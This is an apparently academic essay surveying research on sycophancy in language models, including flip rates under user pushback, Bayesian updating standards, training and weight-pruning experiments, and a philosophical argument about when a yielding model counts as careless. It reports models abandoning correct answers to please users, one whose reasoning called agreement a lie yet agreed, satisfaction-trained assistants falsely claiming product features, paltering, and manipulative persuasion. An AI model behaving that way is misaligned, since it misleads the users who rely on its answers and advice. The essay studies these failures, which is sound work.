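Letting models write more doesn't always help them resist bad objections. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, replied to four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the limit on the length of their answers. Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers when it could write only a few sentences and 13.6% when it could write several paragraphs, though with more space it also corrected many more of its wrong answers. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy but sometimes hides it, when a model invents a calculation or a one-sided argument to justify agreeing.

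Even models that reason can give way when a user keeps objecting. For *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user and write a new challenge each turn, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions contained false assumptions, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Four commercial models endorsed the false assumption in 25% to 51% of these conversations within five turns, and in 65% to 97% within 25. These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model didn't state the correct position at the start. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way least often and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often. All four did better on questions that assumed a stereotype, perhaps because developers train models specifically not to endorse stereotypes.

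Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of four models, three of them commercial. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in. DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted the claim about traffic lights for eleven turns. On the twelfth, its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed without the correction.

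This is a failure of reactivity rather than receptivity, because the model identified the reason but didn't act on it. Tang and colleagues also suggest that the model chooses to please the user, but the evidence for that is weaker. The correct position also appeared in the model's earlier replies, so its reasoning might sometimes repeat the position without endorsing it. A person who has corrected a stranger twenty times may also say "fine, you're right" to end the conversation, and we wouldn't conclude much from that about her ability to recognise a false claim.

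The two studies also found different effects of emotional pressure. In *SPINE*, a model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of plain objections. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that emotional appeals worked slightly less well than repeating the claim. Their appeals followed a script. The simulated user in *SPINE* chose its tactics after reading each reply, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model's position was already weakening.

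### Training as a cause

A model that can reject a bad argument but accepts it when a user makes it seems to have learned to agree with users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested whether training on human ratings causes this, using three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training.

One test challenged language models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models changed to a wrong answer.

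| Model | After predicting text | After sample answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

All three models were most likely to give way before their developers had trained them on any sample answers or preferences. Preference training then reduced yielding in two of them and increased it slightly in the third. Some of the early yielding may just reflect the models' poor grasp of the subject or of conversation, since a model trained only to predict text hasn't been trained to defend an answer.

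Agreement with users' opinions developed differently. On questions about politics, philosophy and language technology, the models sided with the user about 72% of the time after learning to predict text, and 80% to 92% after training on sample answers. Across three tests, covering opinions, correct answers and flattering advice, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

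Human ratings therefore don't seem to be the main cause of the problem in these models, though they can add to it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues argue that this shifts some responsibility from the people who rate answers to the developers who select the training data. But the three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and ratings may matter more in a product whose developer relies on them heavily.

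## Whether models can resist bad objections and still accept good evidence

A developer could reduce a model's flip rate to zero by training it never to change an answer. Like Model B in the three-model example, that model would be no more responsive to reasons than one that gives in to everybody. To judge whether a model changes its mind when it should, we need a standard for how much a piece of evidence should sway it.

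### How far a claim should move a model

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives how confident someone should be in a claim after receiving evidence. That confidence depends on how confident they were before and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer to a question is A and not B, and a source then says that it is B. If the source is right 60% of the time, it says B in 40% of the cases where A is correct and in 60% of the cases where B is correct. The model's confidence in A should now be

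(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

The model should keep its answer but be slightly less sure of it. If the source is right 95% of the time, the calculation becomes

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

The model should then switch to B and be about 83% sure of it. With two possible answers, the model should switch only if the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses this rule to grade models' decisions. A source that is right half the time should make no difference.

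The calculation assumes that only two answers are possible, that the source is equally reliable whichever is correct, and that the model has the correct figure for the source's reliability. It also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, meaning that the model answers correctly on about 80% of the questions where its confidence is 80%. Finally, the source must have some information that isn't already reflected in the model's confidence.

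These conditions rarely hold in conversation, where nobody knows exactly how often a user is right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore treats Bayes' rule as an ideal for judging revisions, not as a description of what models do. The worked case also concerns bare assertions. If a user supplies a proof that the model can check, how often that user has been right before hardly matters.

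A justified revision can still lead to a wrong answer. When a source that is right 95% of the time happens to be wrong, a model that follows it has made no mistake in reasoning, but a flip rate would count the revision as a failure. A flip rate would also miss a model that kept its answer but lost far too much confidence in it.

### Models compared with the standard

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested models in almost exactly the situation of the worked case. They asked a model which of two figures was a city's latitude, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers. They then told it the answer given by a second, fictitious language model and that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. In some conditions the first model could see its original answer,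 and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, reacted too strongly to disagreement. When it couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it only 1.095 times as much. If the opposing advice was 60% accurate, Gemma usually switched unless it had been more than about 92% sure. It would usually have switched in the worked case, where it should have stayed. Even when the advice was no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if it had been less than 77% sure.

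Gemma took reliability into account, since it had to be more confident in its answer to resist more accurate advice. But it gave disagreement too much weight at every accuracy level in this analysis.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect and made the model less likely to change it. Opposing advice changed 85.0% of its answers when they were hidden and 39.2% when they were visible. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average 0.30 too low with the answer hidden, but only 0.09 too high with it visible. In an ordinary conversation a model can see its earlier answers, so its tendency to keep them partly offsets its overreaction to opposing advice, and it can look close to ideal. GPT-4o showed both errors as well.

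In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to questions without an agreed answer, such as whether an action is moral. They asked each model how probable an outcome was, and how likely some evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They then applied Bayes' rule to these figures and compared the result with the probability the model gave after seeing the evidence. This method tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

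Atwell and colleagues also added an opinion about the outcome and attributed it either to a named third person or to the user. The models moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's. This extra effect multiplied the odds of the favoured outcome by about 1.9 in Llama 3.2 3B, but by only about 1.1 in GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers explain the difference as sycophancy. That is plausible, although the user may also know more about the case than the third person does.

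The measure of error is also limited because a model can reach the right degree of confidence without having responded to the reason for it. The ideal figure is based on the evidence alone and gives the user's opinion no weight. Yet adding the opinion sometimes brought a model closer to the ideal, because the model had given the evidence too little weight and the opinion moved its confidence in the right direction.

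### Users and other sources

Much of what researchers call sycophancy may have little to do with users in particular. Shapira and colleagues gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 exam questions that the models had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The user either claimed to believe that answer or attributed it to a friend, a professor or a textbook. Any of these sources could change the models' answers. Experts and reference works had much more influence than the user, and the user had more than the friend.

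The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a professor supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly switched to the professor's.

The researchers tested whether the models were trying to please the user by telling them in some cases that the user would see the reply, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both. The researchers also confirmed in separate checks that the models understood who would see the reply and could act on this when it mattered.

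This is good evidence that the models weren't working out the right answer and then hiding it from the user to win approval. It doesn't rule out a role for approval in their training. A habit of agreeing could persist when the user isn't there, as people often nod while talking on the phone. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only correctness would affect their score, which may have reduced any incentive to please.

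The models that yielded least to users were also the hardest for anyone else to correct. In half of the questions Shapira and colleagues used for this comparison, the model had originally answered wrong and the claim it was shown endorsed the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a credible source's answer 98% of the time.

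Opus 5 would rank far above Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. But Opus 5 accepted only 27% of the credible sources' claims, and since half of those claims were correct, it accepted at most about 54% of the corrections. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' false claims. This is partly excusable because believing a textbook is usually sensible, but Sonnet 5 accepted claims nearly as often from users who offered no support.

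Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, in which case it should revise them less under Bayes' rule. To hold such differences fixed, the researchers varied the instructions while keeping the model the same. The instructions warned only against agreeing too readily with the user, but they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. The two effects were correlated at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for two smaller open ones.

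### Training a model not to yield

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Huanhuan Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to stand firm. They tested four small open models on four sets of questions. When a model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. In a third condition, the user presented the note's content as their own view, beginning with "I think". The table gives the average rates before any extra training, and the last column subtracts the first rate from the second.

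| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure (%) | Wrong answers corrected after a note (%) | Wrong answers corrected after the user's version (%) | Corrections after a note minus yielding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 | +36.6 |

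The last column is close to a discrimination score, and it is negative for both Llama models, which gave in to unsupported disagreement more often than they learned from good evidence. The figures slightly underrate the models, because a correction counts only if the model reaches the right answer, whereas any wrong answer counts as giving in. All four models also learned less from the user's version of the note than from the reference version. We would expect the opposite if they changed their answers mainly to please users.

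Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies to prefer the one that kept a right answer under pressure. On one set of factual claims, Llama 3.1 gave in 32.9 percentage points less often after this training. But it also corrected itself 53.7 points less often when it received a note, and 48.9 points less often when the user supplied the same information. The model seems to have learned to keep its answers whether or not it had a reason to change them.

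On questions about obscure people and things, however, the same training reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and increased its corrections by about 10. Across three of the models, the researchers found a trade-off on nine of twelve sets of questions, but they counted any loss as a trade-off, including some of only one to three points. The training made the fourth model, Qwen3, yield more often. When the researchers trained the models on both kinds of example at once, both behaviours improved in nine of sixteen cases.

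Yang and Yeung convincingly explain why such training often goes wrong. Its examples usually teach a model to resist bare insistence and to accept a message that cites some support, whether or not the source is reliable, so the model can learn only how readily to defer. They demonstrated this with Qwen2.5 7B by varying how much weight the training gave to accepting corrections. Before training, the model followed reliable sources 67% of the time and rejected sources no better than chance 52% of the time. As the weight increased, the first rate rose from 0% to 97%, but the second fell from 85% to 0%, so the model had lost some ability to tell the two kinds of source apart.

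They then trained the model on cases in which each source stated how often it was right. The correct decision depended on whether that figure exceeded the confidence the earlier evidence supported. The model's share of correct decisions rose from 64% to 84%. In simpler tests, it accepted every reliable source and rejected every unreliable one. The trade-off therefore comes at least partly from the training examples developers use.

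The new skill was narrow. Training stated each source's reliability as a decimal. The model also made correct decisions 81% of the time when reliability was given as a percentage, but only 43% of the time when a source claimed to be right in, for example, "3 of 4 comparable cases". Real users don't state their reliability in any form. Because training changes a model's weights, the result doesn't show that the original model could have done as well. Better evidence about the original model is that its correct decisions rose from 64% to 72% when the researchers told it the rule without further training.

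### Removing a thousand weights

Yielding and useful correction may be hard to separate because they depend on some of the same parts of a model. To test this, Shapira and colleagues took 512 examples in which a small model had yielded to a user, and estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of the yielding replies. They excluded the weights that mattered most for answering ordinary questions and following ordinary instructions. Of the rest, they set the 1,000 with the largest estimated effects to zero, or about one in ten million of the model's weights. None of the examples contained a correct suggestion or a claim from a credible source.

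The share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned when a user pushed back fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing 1,000 similar weights at random made no difference. The model did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge, reading and programming.

But it also became harder to correct. The researchers measured how far each claim moved the model, counting changes in confidence even when the answer stayed the same. After the operation, users' false claims moved Llama 35% less, and reliable sources' correct claims moved it 53% less. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reductions were 42% for false claims and 25% for correct ones. The operation therefore weakened the influence of correct claims more than that of false claims in Llama, but less in Qwen.

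The researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. This picked out 39% of the same weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Selecting weights for factual recall gave an overlap of about 1%, while repeating the original selection with different examples of yielding gave 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. Yielding and useful updating therefore share many weights in these models, but far from all of them.

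Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. On one set of questions, between 32 and 45 of the 50 units that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. The internal changes that accompany the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions, with similarity scores from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical. However, the researchers measured both changes against conversations with no second message, so some of the similarity may come from receiving any follow-up at all. A neutral follow-up would have been a better comparison.

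### Weighing claims or adopting them

Two descriptions fit most of these results. Models may have a single capacity for weighing what people assert, which gives assertions too much weight, or they may generally tend to adopt whatever their context says without weighing it. If the second description is correct, a model that accepts a sound correction isn't responding to a reason, because it would have accepted almost anything in its place.

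The effect of reliability favours the first description. The same wrong answer appears in the text whether a friend or a professor endorses it, so a model that just adopted what it read would follow both equally often. The pruned models could also still work out from a few examples what made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" stood for, so the weights that support yielding seem to have a more specific role than using context in general.

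Other results are harder to describe as weighing evidence. Gemma followed advice that was no better than a coin toss. Shapira and colleagues also tested messages in which the user only expressed a hope, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" a particular answer, which is not evidence about a question of fact. Yet Llama 3.1 abandoned 57.7% of its right answers, about as many as when the user claimed to believe the wrong one. Qwen2.5 abandoned 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for a stated belief. Qwen was also much more likely to give in when the user alluded to a reason without giving it, such as by mentioning "the relevant principle", than when the user simply insisted.

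These models could apparently distinguish hopes from beliefs, though. When the researchers instructed them to put truth above the user's approval, Llama's rate of yielding to hopes fell by about two thirds, to 19.0%, while its rate of yielding to beliefs fell by only a quarter. Qwen's rates fell by about a half for hopes and 15% for beliefs. The instruction didn't tell the models which messages expressed hopes, but its mention of approval may have drawn attention to them. It also lowered Qwen's score on general exam questions from 67.9% to 52.4%. Llama's score fell only from 57.0% to 54.6%, so in Llama at least this looks like an ability the model had but wasn't using.

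Models probably do weigh assertions rather than simply adopt them, but they do it crudely. They give a lot of weight to any answer someone puts forward, then adjust for signs of authority or support, whether or not the support is real. Researchers could test this with sources that are usually wrong. If there are two possible answers and a source is right only 10% of the time, its endorsement of B is strong evidence for A. A model that weighs assertions should become surer of A, while one that adopts them should still move towards B.

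### Whether a yielding model still has the right answer

Researchers can also check whether a model that gives in still represents the right answer internally. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used science questions that three small models answered correctly on their own but got wrong once a user stated a mistaken opinion. They studied the models' attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one part of a text to another.

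By around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion had reached the place where the model forms its answer, but the model only began retrieving an answer at layer 17. The heads that normally retrieved the right answer then retrieved the user's instead. When the researchers disabled a few of the earlier heads, which carry the opinion, most of the yielding disappeared and the model answered ordinary questions almost as well as before. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which a model never forms a strong preference for the right answer if a user has already stated a wrong one.

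So the user's opinion seems to interfere with these models' search for the right answer, rather than making them replace an answer they have already found to please the user. But the information needed for the right answer is still in the weights, since disabling the heads brings the answer back. This is rather like Sam forgetting his child during the party.

Disabling the heads might also stop a model from accepting a correct suggestion. Its accuracy on questions without any stated opinion doesn't measure this, so researchers would need to test the model with users who suggest the right answer.

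Chen and colleagues found that when a user only asks "Are you sure?", a separate set of heads suppresses the model's original answer and promotes another. In this case the model has already reached the right answer and moves away from it, as did the models in *SPINE* whose written reasoning still contained the correct position when they gave in.

Models that reason at length may also gradually suppress a right answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity at the end of each sentence of reasoning predicts how strongly the model leans towards the user's wrong answer. The prediction accounted for 74% of the variation in one model with eight billion weights and 48% in the smallest model tested. The paper suggests that the models actively suppress the right answer, but the prediction alone can't establish this, because a model would also lean further towards the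 user's answer if its support for that answer grew while its representation of the right one stayed the same.

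## From test results to a verdict of carelessness

Some models accept bad arguments from users that they would reject elsewhere. On the capacity reading, someone who wants to call such a model careless could argue as follows:

1. Carelessness requires an unused capacity to respond to reasons.
2. A model that recognises a bad argument when nobody is pressing it has this capacity.
3. The same mechanism is at work when the model gives way to that argument.
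4. The model had a fair opportunity to do better.
5. A standard of care applied to it.
6. Therefore, giving way was careless.

Suppose a language model reviews a student's essay about car repairs. The essay says that a car with a dead battery won't start, that a certain car wouldn't start, and that its battery was therefore dead. The model points out that this doesn't follow, since an empty fuel tank would also have kept the car from starting. Later, a user named Owen tells the same model that his car won't start. He uses the same reasoning as the student and says he is going to buy a new battery. The model mentions other possible causes. Owen repeats his argument three times, more impatiently each time, and the model replies that he is right and it must be the battery.

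The conclusion also assumes that an unused capacity is enough for carelessness when there was a fair opportunity to use it and a standard of care. Simester would reject this assumption if "careless" implied a moral fault, but it is plausible if the word expresses a more modest criticism.

### Spotting the fallacy in an essay

One good review doesn't establish a reliable capacity. Researchers could give the model fifty essays on different subjects that contain this fallacy, and fifty that contain a similar but valid argument, such as "A car with a dead battery won't start, this car started, so its battery isn't dead." The valid arguments are needed because a request for a review invites criticism, and a model that found fault with everything would also have caught the student's mistake.

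Even a perfect score would mainly show receptivity. A reviewer asked to look for mistakes has no reason to keep quiet about one, but contradicting Owen means disappointing him. The case of Fred, who could leave his house only to escape a fire, shows why we shouldn't infer too much from success in the easiest circumstances.

We therefore also need to know how often the model keeps a correct answer when users disagree with it. If it does so with 90 of 100 users who object once, and with 70 of 100 who object three times, we have good reason to say it could have stood firm with Owen. If it gives in to everyone who objects twice, the essays show that it can recognise the fallacy but not that it can act on what it recognises. The second premise is plausible only for a model that also usually resists ordinary disagreement.

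### What happens when the model gives way

Owen's insistence may have masked the model's capacity, so that the model could still have assessed the argument but didn't. It may have removed any fair opportunity to use that capacity. Or it may have engaged a different mechanism, such as one that adopts whatever answer the user favours, without involving the mechanism that reviewed the essay.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for a shared mechanism in twelve open models. He identified the attention heads whose output differed most between true and false statements, and those whose output differed most between users' correct and mistaken opinions. In the median model, 67% of the heads on one list were also on the other. When he silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model's rate of agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy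 in judging separate statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these models register the error and agree anyway.

The experiment shows that something associated with false statements is active during the conversation and helps Gemma resist. But Pandey found the heads by comparing mistaken opinions with correct ones, not by comparing conversations in which a model gave in with those in which it didn't. Gemma usually didn't give in, so the signal may have come largely from those conversations and been weak in the ones where it did.

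The unchanged accuracy is also a problem for the third premise. If Gemma judges statements just as well without these heads, other parts of the network must be able to judge them, and its neutral judgements don't depend on the heads that help it resist users. In another model, Qwen3 8B, accuracy stayed at 50%, but that is no better than guessing if half the statements are true.

In the models that Chen and colleagues studied, eight of the ten heads that mattered most for carrying a user's opinion were the same in multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but a bare "Are you sure?" worked through different heads. Whether the mechanism is the same therefore depends on the kind of pressure and on how finely we divide up the network, since every conversation uses the same weights but the heads that matter may differ.

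The third premise is stronger than the capacity reading needs, though. Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed because they want to know whether the process that produced an action responds to reasons. When we accuse someone of leaving a capacity unused, we often mean that the right process wasn't running. A daydreaming goalkeeper, for example, isn't using the processes that normally let him catch the ball. The premise should say only that the capacity was still available when the model gave way.

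Availability is easier to test. After the model has agreed with Owen, we could ask it in the same conversation whether his argument is valid. If it explains the fallacy, the ability was still available despite his insistence. If it defends the argument, and does so whenever a user has insisted, the ability may be unavailable in such conversations, much as grief might have kept Jim from remembering his car check. Silencing attention heads gives weaker evidence, because it can show that the weights contain what the model needs, but not that the model could have used it in an ordinary conversation.

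### Opportunity and the standard of care

By human standards, Owen's impatience isn't much of an obstacle. Mechanics deal with insistent customers every week, and we expect them not to change a diagnosis just because someone is annoyed. But Rudy-Hiller thinks that what we can reasonably expect depends partly on how often people fail in similar situations. In *SPINE*, commercial models mostly gave way eventually to false assumptions like the one about traffic lights. If we judged models by how often other models fail, nearly all of them would have an excuse for giving way in a long argument, and that excuse would get stronger as more developers trained models to agree.

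Failure rates are useful for judging people because we can't redesign human memory or attention. For models, it seems better to ask how small a change would have prevented the failure. If Owen's model stands firm whenever someone asks it to check each step before replying, little prevented it from standing firm without that request. It had much less opportunity to do so if the company had told it never to contradict a customer or had limited it to a single sentence.

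Training doesn't seem to excuse Owen's model, though someone might object that it took away the model's opportunity, since a model doesn't choose how its developers train it. Greenberg excuses a person who grew up under Stalin for dismissing Western criticism of the show trials, but that person had been cut off from the evidence, whereas Owen's model can say what is wrong with his argument. Its tendency to agree seems more like Sam's absorption in his dinner party, which explains why he forgot his child but doesn't excuse him.

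The last premise is that a standard of care applied to the model. The law generally requires us to avoid harming strangers, but we have to help them only if we have a special relationship with them or have taken on a responsibility. Someone who offers advice about car repairs has taken on a responsibility. Klenk likewise thinks that how far we ought to influence people by revealing reasons depends on context, and that lovers and the parents of small children have more latitude than others.

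We can expect the advice Owen gets to meet a standard, as we do with maps. But criticising the model itself assumes that it can owe something to its users, and Sambrotta doubts that models can have commitments. Experiments with good and bad arguments could show that the model left a capacity unused in circumstances where we would call a human adviser careless, but they won't settle whether it can have commitments.

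### Accepting an argument and using one

Even if all the premises were true, the argument would only show that the model was careless in accepting what Owen said, but Klenk's account concerns carelessness in how one influences others. Agreeing with Owen does influence him, since he buys a battery, but the model may have agreed simply because it lost track of the logic. It would then be like the teacher who sincerely tries to explain something and confuses the class.

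Suppose a battery shop uses the same model to answer its customers. A customer writes that her car won't start. The model replies that a dead battery stops a car from starting, that her car won't start, and that she therefore needs a new battery. Nobody has challenged the model's answer and it hasn't changed it, so its flip rate could be zero. Yet if it sends this message only because such messages sell batteries, the message is a clear case of careless influence.

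The abilities to resist bad arguments and to offer good ones may still go together. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 resisted fallacies better than GPT-4 and also wrote arguments that a third model judged more logical, but it compared only these two models. Both wrote worse arguments when they had to defend factual errors. This was almost inevitable, because a valid argument from true premises can't have a false conclusion, so we can't infer from the drop what the models would have written if they had been free to choose.

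### Training for satisfied users

A model that says whatever pleases its users, true or not, would be a good candidate for careless influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training for user satisfaction produces such a model in *Machine Bullshit*. The title refers to Frankfurt's bullshitters, and Klenk compares manipulators to them.

In one experiment, an AI assistant helped people shop for products such as televisions. The researchers either told it that the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

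| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature was there, before training (%) | Claimed the feature was there, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

We can measure discrimination in these claims by subtracting the last row from the first. Before training, the assistant was 75.7 percentage points more likely to say that a product had the feature when it did than when it didn't. After training, the difference was 29.9 points.

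The assistant might have become worse at understanding the product information. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between what the model believes and what it claims. The index is near 0 if claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 if they don't. It uses the absolute value of r because a consistent liar also considers the truth, in order to say the opposite. After training, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

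This resembles the difference between the essay and the conversation with Owen, except that this time the failure is in what the model tells someone else. It is the best evidence here that a model can leave a capacity unused when it influences people. But the models were small, and the training rewarded customer satisfaction before it was known whether the customer was happy with the purchase. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not that every commercial assistant behaves this way.

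Indifference to truth also isn't quite the same as indifference to reasons. The vote-seeking politician says only true things, and her Bullshit Index could be zero. Liang and colleagues come closer to Klenk's concern when they count "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after training, and the estimated harm it did to customers' decisions nearly doubled. These counts are less reliable than the figures in the table, because the human judges barely agreed about which answers were misleading or empty.

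Several larger models also paltered more when they wrote out their reasoning first, but in experiments on yielding, reasoning usually helped models keep correct answers. A model can evidently use extra reasoning to find the right answer or a more appealing way to put things. This is another reason not to treat success at finding right answers as evidence of care in how a model puts things.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages, the audience chose one, and training made messages like the winner more likely. False or misleading content usually increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. But the share for Llama fell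 from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%, and misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to at most 2.6%.

For the functional reading, how El and Zou selected messages matters more than these rates. The training favoured whichever message the audience chose, as in the company's trial of two messages about cancelling a subscription, so even an honest sales pitch was favoured for its effect on the audience. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

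### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied selection for effect on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. In some conversations, the model wrote at least twelve possible replies each time, and a second model sent the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With open models, selecting replies this way increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

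The most persuasive strategy was to offer a lot of facts and evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. To test whether false claims were what persuaded people, they told a Llama model to make up information. It made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive, so the inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims.

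We would expect falsehood to be a by-product of indifference to truth. A liar needs people to believe something false, but a system that selects replies only for their effect selects neither for nor against falsehood. On Klenk's account, the selected replies are careless even when every claim in them is true, because the second model scored them only by how much they would change someone's mind. It is harder to say what was careless. The first model only wrote the replies and the second only chose among them, so the criticism seems to apply to the combination.

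In these experiments, the researchers built the indifference in. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave the model more freedom in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They assigned Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive people or invent information, but otherwise let it choose its methods. In conversations about public policy, 8.8% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. When the researchers told it to use such tactics, the share was 30.3%.

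These figures suggest that the model rarely used such tactics unless told to, although the instruction not to deceive people may partly explain this. It also didn't reliably pick tactics that worked. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common, yet people who encountered them were less likely to be persuaded. The model may have been a poor judge of what persuades people, or it may have resorted to fear when someone was already resisting. In any case, a reply can avoid all eight tactics and still have its content chosen entirely for its expected effect, as the politician's speeches do.

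Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to argue for anything. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human answers to the same questions on Reddit. They used encouragement much more often in conversations about mental health than in other conversations. Only the human answers contained threats.

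This is some evidence against the idea that models are generally indifferent to reasons, since appeals to logic can at least reveal reasons. But the label "logical appeal" covers bad logic as well as good, so it would presumably include the shop's argument for buying a new battery.

### A test with two messages

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that persuasion tests range from honest advocacy on social issues to deceiving another model into accepting a false claim. None of the experiments described above recorded which argument a model chose when offered a sound one and a more persuasive unsound one. That choice would be better evidence about carelessness than the number of people the model persuaded.

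Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. We could do this with the battery shop. The model must persuade a customer to have her battery tested by sending one of two messages. One says that dim headlights and a clicking noise are signs of a weak battery, and that her car has both. The other uses the fallacy from the essay. We also tell the model how many earlier customers each message persuaded, and vary these figures. The table shows what we would expect from models with different aims.

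| What the model aims at | Sound message persuades more people | Both persuade equally | Unsound message persuades more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion alone | Sound | Either | Unsound |
| Persuasion first, soundness as a tie-breaker | Sound | Sound | Unsound |
| Revealing reasons | Sound | Sound | Sound |

These models look the same in the first column, which is why the politician is such a hard case when voters are good judges. The middle column shows the difference between complete indifference and a weak preference for soundness. A model that uses soundness only to break ties isn't indifferent in Klenk's sense, but we still wouldn't want its advice when bad arguments are more persuasive.

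Researchers should check in separate conversations that the model can tell which message is sound. If it can and still sends the fallacious one, that is evidence of an unused capacity to reveal reasons, which no test of the model's own answers can provide. Researchers should also vary the instructions, because a model told to persuade as many customers as possible might send the fallacious message to follow those instructions.

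### What each reading implies

The three readings differ on Owen's model, and they differ more sharply on a weaker model that accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often under every reasonable setting. Suppose this weaker model also tells Owen he is right.

| Reading | Owen's model, which spotted the fallacy in the essay | The weaker model, with no discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Careless, if the capacity was available, little stood in its way and it can owe its users care | Not careless |
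| Concern | Careless, if it can care about Owen or the truth and agreed because it cared too little | Not careless on Greenberg's and Simester's versions |
| Functional | Careless, if the agreement is there for its effect on Owen and not to show him his reasons | Careless under the same condition |

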